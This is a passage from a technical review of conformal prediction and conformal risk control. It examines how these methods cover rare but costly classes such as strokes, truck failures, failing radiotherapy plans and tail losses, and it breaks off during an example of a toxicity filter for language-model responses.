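As the number of classes grows, more of them are likely to have low coverage by chance. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten calibration cases has about a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. With 1,000 such classes, about 107 would fall below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for every class.

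### Pooling classes

When a class has too few cases, a developer can pool it with other classes, but this gives up the guarantee for that class. Ding and colleagues propose clustered conformal prediction, which pools classes with similar scores. The method uses part of the calibration set to summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, then groups the classes with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It calibrates one threshold per cluster on the remaining cases. Classes with too few cases to group this way go into a "null" cluster, which uses a single threshold calibrated on all classes together.

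Clustered conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average within each cluster. If the cumulative score distributions of every two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε at any point, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. But a class with only a handful of cases has too little data to estimate ε well. Classes in the null cluster get no protection beyond the shared threshold.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with a 90% target. On ImageNet, a shared threshold gave 89.8% coverage overall, but only 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. The table shows the results for ImageNet (1,000 roughly balanced classes) and iNaturalist (663 families of organisms, highly imbalanced). The score is one minus the classifier's probability. The coverage gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

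| Dataset | Average calibration cases per class | Shared threshold: set size, gap | Mondrian: set size, gap | Clustered: set size, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 1.9, 5.2 | 354.4, 7.7 | 2.5, 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 1.9, 5.2 | 4.2, 2.8 | 2.7, 2.8 |
| iNaturalist | 10 | 3.1, 7.0 | 469.4, 8.7 | 3.1, 6.9 |
| iNaturalist | 75 | 3.2, 7.0 | 55.3, 4.8 | 3.8, 5.3 |

The gap counts coverage above 90% as well as below. With ten cases per class, Mondrian calibration has the largest gap, partly because labels with infinite thresholds are in every set and so have 100% coverage, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Clustering matches Mondrian calibration's gap with smaller sets on ImageNet with 75 cases per class, but does little better than a shared threshold on iNaturalist with ten. Ding and colleagues recommend clustering when classes have around 20 to 75 cases on average, and Mondrian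 calibration when even the rarest class has about 100.

Medical knowledge can replace the clustering step. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) give a diagnosis its own threshold if it has at least ten calibration cases. Otherwise, they calculate its threshold from all the cases in the same group, such as diseases of the same body system or of similar severity. They predicted patients' main discharge diagnoses from admission notes in the MIMIC intensive-care records, with a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases. In the hardest of their three datasets, only about 313 of the 1,054 diagnoses appeared in the calibration set, and about 17 had ten cases or more.

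| Method | Average coverage of diagnoses with one to nine calibration cases | Average set size, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 79.3% | 27.9 |
| Clustered | 79.3% | 27.8 |
| A threshold for each diagnosis | 62.6% | 21.4 |
| Grouped by severity | 80.6% | 33.9 |
| Grouped by body system | 82.6% | 67.8 |

Grouping by body system raised coverage of these diagnoses by about three percentage points over a shared threshold, but coverage was still below 90% and the sets were more than twice as large. The group's threshold depends mostly on its common diagnoses, which use their own thresholds instead, so the rare diagnoses that rely on the group's threshold have no guarantee of 90% coverage. Clustering performed almost exactly like a shared threshold because it put nearly all diagnoses in the null cluster.

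The 62.6% for separate thresholds is consistent with the Mondrian guarantee. The strict rule would have included any diagnosis with fewer than nine cases in every set, covering it completely. The implementation evidently gave such diagnoses finite thresholds instead, and it never predicted diagnoses that were absent from the calibration set. A hospital should check how its software handles diagnoses with few or no calibration cases, because leaving stroke out of every set is far more harmful than including it in every set.

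### Filtering labels by rank

*Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (Shi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces RC3P, a method designed to make the sets smaller while keeping the guarantee for each class. RC3P adds a second condition to Mondrian calibration. A label enters the set only if its score is at most the class threshold and the classifier ranks it among the top k labels, where k differs by class.

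Suppose the target miss rate for stroke is 10%, and the classifier ranks stroke among its top four labels for 96% of stroke patients. RC3P can then set k to 4, which misses 4% of strokes, and calibrate the stroke threshold to a miss rate of 6%. Together the two conditions exclude stroke for at most 10% of these patients. The prediction set no longer includes stroke when it ranks fifth or lower, however loose the threshold is.

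This needs more data than Mondrian calibration, because a 6% target requires at least 16 strokes instead of nine. The theorem also takes the 4% figure as known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. If the true share of strokes outside the top four were 10%, all nine strokes in a sample would still rank in the top four 39% of the time. Shi and colleagues allow for estimation error by raising the target coverage by an amount proportional to 1/√n_y, which they tune on the calibration data.

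They tested RC3P on four image collections after removing training images so that the smallest class had as few as a tenth as many as the largest. The table gives average set sizes for one of these settings at a 90% target. Here, a label's score is the sum of the probabilities of the labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability.

| Dataset | Mondrian | Clustered | RC3P |
|---|---|---|---|
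| CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 22.0 |
| mini-ImageNet | 26.1 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Food-101 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 21.6 |

Across all settings, RC3P's sets were about a quarter smaller than those of the better alternative. Shi and colleagues tuned the methods so that few classes fell below 90% coverage. Under RC3P, at most 3% of classes did so on the three collections with about a hundred classes, and at most 16% on CIFAR-10. RC3P made no difference to set size on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, so a scan classifier with ten diagnoses might not benefit either.

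The size of the improvement depends on the score. On the full ImageNet collection, RC3P's sets averaged 6.5 labels. Clustering's sets averaged 66.3 labels under the score just described and 8.8 under the simpler one-minus-probability score.

More importantly for rare classes, the training data were imbalanced, but the calibration and test sets had equal numbers of images from each class, so the experiments don't show how RC3P performs with nine calibration cases. RC3P also helps less if the classifier ranks the dangerous label low. If the classifier ranks stroke ninth or lower among ten labels in a tenth or more of stroke cases, k must be at least 9, and the filter removes almost nothing.

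### Methods for long-tailed data

A long-tailed dataset has a few very common classes and many very rare ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, in which Ding and colleagues introduced macro-coverage, uses two such collections of photographs, Pl@ntNet-300K with 1,081 plant species and iNaturalist 2018 with 8,142 species. Some species have no calibration images. On such data, Mondrian calibration and RC3P produce very large sets, and clustering falls back on the shared threshold for most of the rare classes.

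One of their methods, prevalence-adjusted softmax, divides the classifier's probability for each label by the label's share of the training data and applies the same threshold to every ratio. In the running example, a 0.4% probability of stroke is 0.8 times its prevalence. A condition that makes up 5% of cases would need a probability of 4% to reach the same ratio. The method guarantees only marginal coverage, but it is designed to give the best macro-coverage at a given set size.

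Two further methods start from Mondrian thresholds and move them towards the shared threshold. Interp-Q takes a weighted average of the two. It is simple and did well in the experiments, but it has no coverage guarantee, not even a marginal one. Fuzzy classwise conformal prediction calculates each class's threshold from all the calibration cases, giving more weight to cases from classes that are about as common. The reasoning is that a classifier tends to give low probabilities to all rarely seen classes. A final calibration step on separate cases (5,000 in the experiments) restores the marginal guarantee. Weighting classes by the similarity of their observed scores worked less well, probably because a few cases per class give a very noisy estimate of how the scores are distributed.

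Three endangered plants illustrate the results at a 90% marginal target. For the dawn redwood, with 410 photographs, a shared threshold gave 50% coverage with sets of 1.3 species on average. Mondrian calibration gave 100% coverage with sets of 717 species, and prevalence-adjusted softmax gave 100% with sets of 4.6. For two rarer species, with 35 photographs and four, the shared threshold gave 0% coverage and the other two methods gave 100%. The sets for these species had more than 720 species under Mondrian calibration and fewer than nine under prevalence-adjusted softmax.

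These figures are encouraging because a botanist can check nine candidates but not 720. But they concern three selected species, and for a plant with four photographs, 100% coverage may be measured on a single test image. To measure class coverage more reliably, Ding and colleagues also made smaller versions of the collections, with 330 and 857 species and 100 test images per species. Their methods again gave better class coverage for a given set size than a shared threshold. However, the smaller versions exclude the rarest species, so the most reliable measurements don't cover the classes with the least data.

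Ding and colleagues also simulated people choosing a label from the set. With Mondrian sets, an expert who always recognises the right label does well, but someone who guesses at random from 720 labels is almost always wrong. With the fuzzy method, accuracy fell much less when the simulated person often guessed.

A user can also give some classes more weight. When Ding and colleagues put extra weight on 33 at-risk plant species, coverage of those species rose, the sets grew slightly, and coverage of other species did not noticeably change.

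### Coverage for every input

Class coverage is still an average over the patients in a class. If a system misses 10% of strokes, all of the misses could be in patients whose scans look unusual. A patient might prefer a stronger guarantee of 90% coverage for people with exactly the same scan and medical history.

Barber and colleagues make the impossibility result mentioned earlier precise for predictions of a number, such as blood pressure. If a method guarantees coverage at every input without assumptions about the data, its prediction sets must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

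A similar argument works for labels. For any scan x, there could be a second population identical to the first except that every scan in a tiny region around x shows a stroke. If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain no scan from it, so the calibration data will be the same in both populations and the method must return the same sets. In the second population, sets for scans in that region are correct only if they contain stroke, so the method must include stroke there at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other label and almost every scan, so with ten labels, the sets must contain at least nine on average.

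The argument doesn't apply to stroke as a class. A particular scan may never appear twice, but stroke has a known, positive prevalence, so a large enough calibration set will contain examples of it.

Even coverage at every input wouldn't be enough to protect a rare class. In the earlier example, where 50 strokes look exactly like 2,450 ordinary scans, prediction sets that leave out stroke could meet a 90% guarantee at each of these inputs and still miss all 50 strokes. Ding and colleagues (2023) make the related point that when an image fully determines its label, as a photograph of a dog does, coverage at a single input is hard to interpret, and coverage by class is the more natural goal.

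A developer worried about particular patients can define narrower groups in advance, since Mondrian calibration can split cases by any combination of input and label. For example, stroke patients under 45 could have their own threshold. If they account for a tenth of strokes, or 0.05% of all cases, collecting the nine examples needed for a 10% miss rate would take about 18,000 records.

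## What experiments show about coverage of rare, costly classes

A system with a shared threshold can miss a rare class entirely, but how often this happens depends on the classifier and the data. Experiments have largely established how often it happens under marginal calibration, but there is much less experimental evidence for conformal risk control (CRC) when misses have unequal losses.

### A benchmark on 15 imbalanced datasets

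The earlier figure of 30.5% for average minority-class coverage comes from a benchmark that Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal published in July 2026. They compared ways of calibrating prediction sets on 15 public datasets. Each dataset is a table of records with two classes, the rarer of which is the minority. The minority makes up 30% of the records in a set of German loan applications, but only 0.17% in a set of card payments, where the minority is fraudulent payments. Most of the minority classes are harmful to miss, such as malignant breast lesions or dangerous rock bursts in mines, but a few are not, such as people who earn more than $50,000.

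They trained seven kinds of classifier on each dataset and used the output probabilities either unchanged or after one of two standard corrections, Platt scaling or isotonic regression. They ran each of the 315 resulting combinations with ten random seeds. The coverage target was always 90%. When a prediction set contained both labels or neither, the system abstained and passed the case to a human reviewer.

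| Method | Minority coverage | Average set size | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, threshold tuned to costs | 80.0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Marginal calibration | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| Mondrian calibration | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |
| Cost-controlled Mondrian | 97.7% | 1.71 | 71.9% |

The single-label method predicts the minority label whenever the classifier gives that label a probability above 1/11. If the probabilities are accurate, this is the best cut-off when missing a minority case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Although the method has no coverage guarantee, it found 80% of minority cases, far more than the marginally calibrated sets covered. A developer who replaced such a classifier with marginal prediction sets would gain a guarantee but miss most minority cases.

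Mondrian calibration restored coverage of the minority class, but partly by returning both labels more often. The averages in the table imply that about 8% of sets contained both labels under marginal calibration, 37% under Mondrian calibration and 71% under the cost-controlled version. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so a system that returned both for a random 71% of cases would cover 71% of the minority even if it couldn't tell the classes apart. The reviewers still have to find the minority cases among the records they receive.

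The most extreme result comes from sensor records of Scania heavy trucks, where 1.7% of records show a failure in the air pressure system. With gradient-boosted classifiers, marginal calibration covered 0.8% of the failures and Mondrian calibration covered 89.8%. The cost-controlled version apparently sent 34.1% of records to technicians, or about 20 reviews for each failure in the data.

The guarantee did nothing to prevent this because, when every miss has a loss of 1, it implies only that m ≤ α/π. With α = 0.1 and π = 0.017, that bound allows a miss rate of up to 100%. The same is true of nine of the 15 datasets, because their minority makes up less than 10% of records. Where the bound does constrain the minority, coverage can still fall almost to the lowest value allowed. In a dataset of credit-card clients in Taiwan, 22.1% defaulted, so the bound guarantees that sets cover at least 55%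 of defaulters on average. Marginal calibration covered 57.7%. If close to 10% of all clients were missed, more than nine in ten of those missed were defaulters.

### When human review is worth its cost

Singh and colleagues also derive a break-even cost, the most that a review can cost before abstention becomes more expensive than letting the classifier decide alone. It is

[(1−π) × C_FP × (f₁ − f₂) + π × C_FN × (m₁ − m₂)] / r.

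C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN is the cost of missing a dangerous case. For the classifier alone, f₁ is the share of ordinary cases it wrongly flags, and m₁ is the share of dangerous cases it misses. The values f₂ and m₂ are the same shares for the decisions the set-based system makes without a reviewer, and r is the abstention rate. The numerator is the cost of the errors avoided per case, and dividing it by r gives the saving per review.

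Suppose that in the running example of 10,000 scans and 50 strokes, a missed stroke costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. The classifier alone misses 10 strokes and raises 500 false alarms, for a total cost of 1,500. The set-based system misses 5 strokes and raises 100 false alarms, for a total of 600, but it also sends 2,000 scans to a doctor. It therefore saves 900 on errors and breaks even if each review costs 0.45.

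The formula assumes the reviewer is always right. If the 2,000 scans include 30 strokes and the doctor misreads one scan in ten in each class, the doctor will miss 3 strokes and raise 197 false alarms. These errors add 497 to the cost and lower the break-even to about 0.20. Singh and colleagues calculate that review still saves money under their standard costs as long as reviewers are wrong less than 18% of the time. They also expect tired reviewers to make more errors, so a system that abstains often may reduce the reviewer accuracy it depends on.

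The break-even formula has the same weakness as any average cost, because it adds savings on false alarms to savings on misses. A system that missed three more strokes than the classifier alone would lose 300 units, but avoiding 400 false alarms would still leave it 100 units ahead. The formula would then count the reviews as worthwhile if they cost less than 100 units in total, even though the system would be more dangerous than the classifier alone.

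### How far to trust the benchmark

The study is a preprint, and several of its figures conflict. Tuning the threshold to costs gives an average cost per case of 0.340 in the main table but 0.510 in the text. No cases go to review under this method, so a different review cost can't explain the difference.

The costs reported for the cost-controlled method are also hard to reconcile. The text gives a cost of 0.313 per case when a review costs 0.5, but at the 71.9% abstention rate in the table, reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case. The table gives a total cost of only 0.021, so it probably assumes free reviews. That would also explain why the method abstains so often. It may abstain less when reviews cost 0.5, but the paper doesn't give the abstention rate for that setting.

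If the table leaves out the cost of reviews, its figures imply a break-even cost of (0.340 − 0.021)/0.719, or about 0.44 per review. The text reports a saving of 38.6% at a cost of 0.5 per review, which is above break-even. The benchmark therefore gives only weak evidence that cost-controlled abstention saves money when a review costs 0.5.

The text also conflicts with a second table on isotonic regression. The text says it reduces the average set for random forests from 1.42 labels to 1.35, but in the table the sets for random forests and a closely related method grow from 1.22 labels to 1.40, and abstention rises from 26.2% to 41.3%. The table is more plausible, because Mondrian calibration depends only on how a new case ranks against the calibration cases of each class. Isotonic regression never reverses that ranking, but it gives many neighbouring cases the same probability, and a threshold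 that falls on such a group must include the whole group. With the same calibration cases, the sets therefore can't shrink. Platt scaling preserves the ranking, and in the table it changes the average set size by at most 0.02.

The statistical tests also overstate how certain the results are. Singh and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰ for the gain in minority coverage, but the 315 combinations aren't independent, because they reuse the same 15 datasets. Some datasets are also small. Only 5.3% of the 937 records in the oil-spill data show a spill, so a calibration set with a fifth of the records would contain about ten spills, just above the minimum of nine for a 90% target.

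These problems cast little doubt on the difference in coverage between marginal and Mondrian calibration, which is very large, appears with all seven classifiers, and agrees with earlier results on skin lesions, photographs and drug-like molecules. The molecule study, *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, also provides a separate check on cost. With a wrong call costing 5 units and a lab assay 0.5, marginal calibration had a net value of −1,336.6 over 1,000 minority compounds, only slightly better than the −1,496 of a classifier that never abstained. Mondrian calibration had a net value of +220.4. Its net value remained higher when the cost of a wrong call ranged from 1 to 50 and the cost of an assay from 0.2 to 2. However, this calculation leaves out the majority compounds, some of which Mondrian calibration may also send to the lab.

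### Tests of conformal risk control itself

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues includes a CRC-based system that abstains to keep its risk within a limit. The text and tables give no minority coverage for this system. The only result given for it is that its expected costs were significantly higher than those of cost-controlled Mondrian calibration, which doesn't show how many minority cases it missed.

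#### Random costs on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment by Bates and colleagues comes closer to testing unequal losses, although it used the high-probability method (RCPS) with δ = 0.1 instead of CRC. Its results pool all 1,000 classes, so they can't show how often the prediction sets missed the costly ones.

The risk limit of 0.1 allowed many misses. With losses drawn at random between 0 and 1 and roughly equal numbers of images per class, missing everything would give an average loss of about 0.5. The system could miss every image in the 105 or so classes with the highest losses and still have a risk of about 0.1. The design also gave high-loss classes no extra protection. The sets added labels in order of probability, so they would cover two equally difficult classes equally well even if one had a loss of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Because the losses were random, the high-loss classes were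 no rarer or harder to recognise than the others. The experiment confirms, as intended, that the method can limit the average loss when losses differ between classes.

#### Polyps that the average leaves out

Results in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) help show whether CRC spreads an average loss of 0.1 across all polyps or concentrates it in a few. Luo and Zhou applied CRC to 798 images from the same public collections that Angelopoulos and colleagues used. In each of 100 random splits, they used 70% of the images for calibration and 30% for testing. At α = 0.1, the outlines contained 90.0% of the polyp pixels on average, as intended, but the standard deviation was 25.1 percentage points.

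A standard deviation of 25.1 points is very large for an average of 90%. The maximum possible is 30 points, which would occur if the model captured nine polyps in ten perfectly and missed the tenth completely. If the 25.1 points describe differences between images, as the paper's histogram of coverage suggests, the model must have missed more than half of the polyp in at least 4.6% of images.

Luo and Zhou reduced the spread without changing the average much. For each image, their method selects the smallest set of pixels that holds a fixed share of the total predicted probability, so the cut-off adapts to the image. Correcting the probabilities with isotonic regression lowered the standard deviation to 16.1 points. They then grouped the images by total predicted probability, a rough measure of predicted polyp size, and calibrated each group separately. This version had a standard deviation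 of 15.8 points and average coverage of 90.8%.

Their groups come from the model's own output, so a polyp that the model barely detects is grouped with small predicted polyps, whatever its real size. *ReCIRC* has a similar limitation. In its experiments that divide the images into five groups, the groups come from a measure of the model's uncertainty. It achieved the lowest average risk in the worst-performing group across eight test settings, although its lead over one competitor was sometimes within sampling error. These results show that losses under CRC are uneven across groups, but not whether they are higher for the most dangerous polyps.

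A stricter limit would leave out fewer polyps but include more healthy tissue in the outlines. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), applying CRC to a trained polyp model with a limit of 1% missed pixels produced outlines that included as much as 80% of the healthy pixels. Training the model to account for the risk limit reduced that share by 23% to 42% on average.

#### Radiotherapy plans that fail inspection

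Before a hospital treats a cancer patient with intensity-modulated radiotherapy, physicists deliver the planned beams to a measuring device and check what percentage of points receive the right dose. A plan fails if this percentage, called the gamma passing rate, is below 95%. Measuring takes time, sometimes overnight or at weekends, and nearly every plan passes. In *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance*, He, Adam and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which plans could safely skip the measurement.

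The dataset had 988 plans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, of which 19 (1.9%) failed. The model predicts an interval for the passing rate, and a plan skips measurement only if the whole interval is above 95%. The loss is 1 if a failing plan skips measurement and 0 otherwise. The results are for α = 0.1 with the plans pooled, averaged over three random splits.

| Method | Failing plans caught | Safe plans that skip measurement |
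|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate without an interval | 0% | 97% |
| Split conformal prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Conformal risk control | 100% | 28% |
| CRC built into training | 100% | 76% |

This evidence is unusually direct because the study reports results separately for the dangerous class. Split conformal prediction caught every failing plan, but only by sending every plan for measurement. CRC caught them all while sparing more than a quarter of the safe plans from measurement. The training-aware version spared three quarters, although He and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the interval widths during training may lose the formal guarantee.

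The guarantee doesn't explain why CRC caught every failing plan. Even if every failing plan had skipped measurement, the average loss would have been about 0.019, well below the limit of 0.1. The calibration rule as He and colleagues state it would allow intervals of zero width, which would presumably do no better than the predicted rate alone. Yet the CRC intervals were more than ten percentage points wide. Part of that width may come from taking the lowest of five models' lower bounds for each plan.

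Limiting misses to 10% of failing plans with this loss would have required setting α to about 0.0019. That requires at least 519 calibration plans, more than half of those available. Mondrian calibration would have required nine of the 19 failing plans.

The small number of failing plans also limits what a perfect result can show. Even if all 19 had been test cases, a system that misses 15% of failing plans would catch all 19 about 5% of the time. He and colleagues also calibrated on plans from one period and tested on plans from another, which included only four failing plans. They report that CRC caught 91% of the failing plans, with a spread of one percentage point over three runs. A single run with four failing plans can only produce 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

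#### Railway signals

In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested CRC on railway signal detection, where one kind of miss is clearly worse than another. They collected 3,414 images from videos filmed in train cabs on French railway lines. A detector draws a box around each signal, and λ sets how much margin to add to every box. One of their losses is the share of signals that the enlarged boxes don't fully cover.

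With α = 0.1, the measured risk was between 0.09 and 0.12 for the three detectors that CRC could calibrate. For two other detectors, no value of λ satisfied the rule. On some images these detectors drew no box for the margin to enlarge, so the loss stayed at 1 however large λ became. This breaks the condition that the loss must be at most α at λ_max. It is also a safety problem that more calibration data can't fix, because the developer needs a detector that finds more signals.

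Andéol and colleagues average the risk over images without separating the types of signal, so a missed stop signal counts the same as a missed signal to proceed. An image without a signal has zero loss, which lowers the average. If half the images contained no signal, a risk of 0.1 would mean missing, on average, 20% of the signals in each image that had any.

### How direct the evidence is

| Study | Method tested | Do losses differ by class? | Results reported for |
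|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Marginal and Mondrian calibration | No | The minority class |
| Bates and colleagues | RCPS | Yes, at random | All classes together |
| Xu and colleagues, retinal images | CRC | Yes, doubled for severe grades | All grades together |
| Luo and Zhou | CRC | No | Differences between images |
| He and colleagues | CRC | Yes, only failing plans count | Failing and safe plans separately |
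| Andéol and colleagues | CRC | No | All images together |

Strong evidence from several research groups, across many classifiers and kinds of data, shows that marginal coverage leaves rare classes poorly covered, and the mechanism is well understood. This evidence also applies to CRC when every miss has the same loss, because CRC then chooses the same threshold as split conformal prediction. CRC with a 0/1 loss would therefore also have covered 0.8% of truck failures.

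The evidence doesn't apply to CRC with a high loss for the dangerous class. If a missed truck failure had a loss of 10, a false alarm a loss of 1 and α were still 0.1, the miss rate could be at most 0.1/(0.017 × 10), or 59%, so CRC would have to cover at least 41% of failures on average. This follows from the theorem, provided the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Experiments could still show how far the miss rate falls below the bound, how large the sets become, and what happens to the dangerous class when α is too high for the bound to limit its miss rate.

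Tests that could answer these questions are harder to find. He and colleagues report results for the dangerous class, but their limit was too loose to constrain it. The retinal-image study by Xu and colleagues and the CNCRC abstract do not report coverage by grade or diagnosis. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the problem in factory inspection, where CRC might never cover a rare defect and a separate threshold for each defect gives uninformative sets. It tests a replacement for CRC that limits the average risk across groups of items and gives severe defects more weight.

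The card-payment data in the benchmark would be large enough for a direct test. A fifth of the 284,807 payments would contain about 97 frauds. At α = 0.05, limiting misses to 10% of frauds requires a loss of about 294 per missed fraud and at least 5,881 calibration payments, about a tenth of that fifth. Testing on another fifth would measure a miss rate near 10% to within about six percentage points. A researcher could then raise α in steps to 0.5, where the bound would allow every fraud to be missed, and record how many frauds the prediction sets omit and how many honest payments go to a reviewer.

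## Controlling the worst losses instead of the average

A developer can limit the losses in the worst cases instead of the average loss over all cases. In the running example, missed dangerous cases have the largest losses, so this approach can protect the dangerous class, but only with a suitable loss function and limit.

### Quantiles and CVaR

Suppose ten cases have these losses, in order:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 40.

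The mean is 6. The 90% quantile is the smallest value that at least 90% of the losses do not exceed, which here is the ninth loss, 8. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the worst 20%, it is the average of 8 and 40, or 24. When the fraction does not match a whole number of cases, CVaR includes only part of one case. The worst 15% consists of the 40 and half of the 8, so its average is (40 + 4)/1.5 = 29.3.

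| Measure | Largest loss is 40 | Largest loss is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 42 |
| 90% quantile | 8 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 24 | 204 |

A limit on a quantile restricts how often losses exceed a level, but not by how much. CVaR depends on the size of every loss in the tail. Below, τ is the tail fraction, such as 0.2 for the worst 20%, c is the limit on a quantile or on CVaR, and α is the limit on the average loss.

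### Limiting a quantile with CRC

CRC can already limit a quantile. The 90% quantile is at most c exactly when at most 10% of losses exceed c. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore replace each loss with a 0/1 loss, which is 1 if the original loss exceeds c and 0 otherwise. They then apply the ordinary CRC rule with τ as the limit:

(number of calibration losses above c + 1)/(n+1) ≤ τ.

For example, a hospital might require that a model miss more than a fifth of the polyp in at most 5% of images. With 199 calibration images, the rule allows nine such images, because (9 + 1)/200 is 0.05. The guarantee doesn't limit how much of the polyp the model misses in those images, so it could miss the polyp entirely.

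### High-probability bounds on tail measures

CVaR needs more than this, because it depends on the sizes of the losses in the tail. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), by Snell, Zollo and colleagues, handles CVaR and any other measure that is a weighted average of quantiles. Equal weights on all quantiles give the mean, and equal weights on only the top 20% give CVaR for the worst 20%.

The method sorts the calibration losses, then inverts a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a given distribution. This gives a lower confidence bound on the share of future losses at or below each value. In the ten-loss example, 90% of the losses are at most 8, but the bound might guarantee only 65%. The method then calculates the chosen measure as if the bound were the true distribution, which makes large losses as common as the bound allows.

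With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously for every loss value and therefore for every such measure. A developer can look at the mean, a quantile and CVaR without further correction. To compare several predictors, the developer divides δ by the number of predictors.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) constructs the upper bound differently, using the calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into bins. For each way a batch of test losses could fall into the bins, it computes the risk with every loss raised to the top of its bin. The distribution of these risks gives the confidence bound. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation for large samples, so the method approximates it by simulation.

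### CVaR without a confidence parameter

Unlike CRC, whose guarantee averages over calibration sets, both methods require the user to choose δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether CVaR could have a guarantee like CRC's. Their approach to quantiles doesn't carry over directly, because which cases fall in the worst 20% depends on the whole distribution of losses. As a result, no obvious fixed loss has CVaR as its average.

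*Conformal Risk Training* answers the question with a known formula for CVaR:

CVaR = minimum over t of { t + (1/τ) × E[max(L − t, 0)] }.

For a given t, the formula averages the amounts by which losses exceed t, divides by τ and adds t. In the ten-loss example with τ = 0.2, t = 0 gives 30, t = 5 gives 24 and t = 20 gives 30. The minimum is 24, which is the CVaR. A badly chosen t overestimates the CVaR, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

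The developer can therefore fix t in advance and replace each loss L with

t + max(L − t, 0)/τ.

If the original loss never rises with λ, neither does the new one, so the ordinary CRC rule applies, with the loss bound B transformed in the same way. CRC keeps the average of the new loss at or below c, and CVaR can't be higher than that average, so CVaR is also at most c. As with ordinary CRC, the most inclusive setting must meet the limit.

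The theorem covers a wider family of measures, called optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

minimum over t of { t + E[φ(L − t)] }.

Here φ is a nondecreasing convex function with φ(0) = 0 and, at 0, either a slope of 1 or a kink with slopes on either side of 1. Setting φ(x) = x gives the mean and the original CRC theorem, while φ(x) = max(x, 0)/τ gives CVaR. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same CVaR formula for online control against an adversary.

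The value of t must not depend on the calibration data, since tuning it on that data would break exchangeability. *Conformal Risk Training* recommends choosing t on separate data, such as the training set, by finding the value that gives the least conservative threshold. The guarantee still holds if t is poorly chosen, but the system will be more conservative than necessary.

The paper describes its bound as certain rather than high-probability, which means only that the bound has no δ. Like CRC's guarantee, it averages over calibration sets, so a particular set can still give a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. A similar method exceeded the limit in 35% of trials in the polyp comparison by Huang and colleagues.

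#### The battery experiment

*Conformal Risk Training* tested CVaR control on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next 24 hourly prices, and an optimiser turns the predictions into a charging plan. The system then multiplies the plan by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the battery idle. Calibration chooses the largest multiplier that keeps CVaR within the limit.

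Ordinary CRC doesn't apply here because scaling up a plan increases the loss on days when it loses money but increases the profit on days when it makes money. A second theorem allows this for CVaR. If t is at least 0, the transformed loss is the same on every profitable day, regardless of the size of the profit, and on losing days it never falls as the multiplier grows.

The table shows the average CVaR for ten pretrained networks.

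| Limit c | Worst 10% of days | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 6.6 |

CVaR averaged between 65% and 81% of the limit, so the method was noticeably conservative. When the limit was 10, applying it to the worst 1% of days instead of the worst 10% reduced the operator's objective, which is mostly profit, from 35.6 to 9.0. Training the price model with the calibration step included improved the objective by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibrating it only after training.

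For the worst 10% and 5%, the tuned value of t was zero or close to it. At t = 0, the rule limits the average loss, with profitable days counted as zero, to τ × c. The method was therefore close to ordinary CRC with a stricter limit in six of the nine settings. This weakens the paper's evidence that results barely depend on t, because one of its two tests changed t by up to 50%, which makes little or no difference when t is at or near zero. For the worst 1%, where t was clearly positive, halving it reduced the objective by about 15%.

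The guarantee also assumes that losses never exceed 100, a limit the researchers chose because the training and validation data contained no larger loss. An unprecedented price spike could cause a larger one, and price spikes are a large part of what an operator would want a tail limit to cover.

### Tail risk in language-model responses

Large language models rarely produce very toxic answers, but one such answer can do serious harm. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, calibrate a filter for these answers. They sample prompts from the population of interest and generate several responses to each. Human raters and an automatic scorer such as Detoxify both rate the toxicity of every response, and the human ratings count as the truth.

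The filter keeps the responses whose machine score is below λ, so here a larger λ is more permissive. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses it keeps. If it keeps none, the model declines to answer and the loss is zero. Suppose four responses to a prompt have these invented scores:

| Response | Machine score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
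| C | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 |

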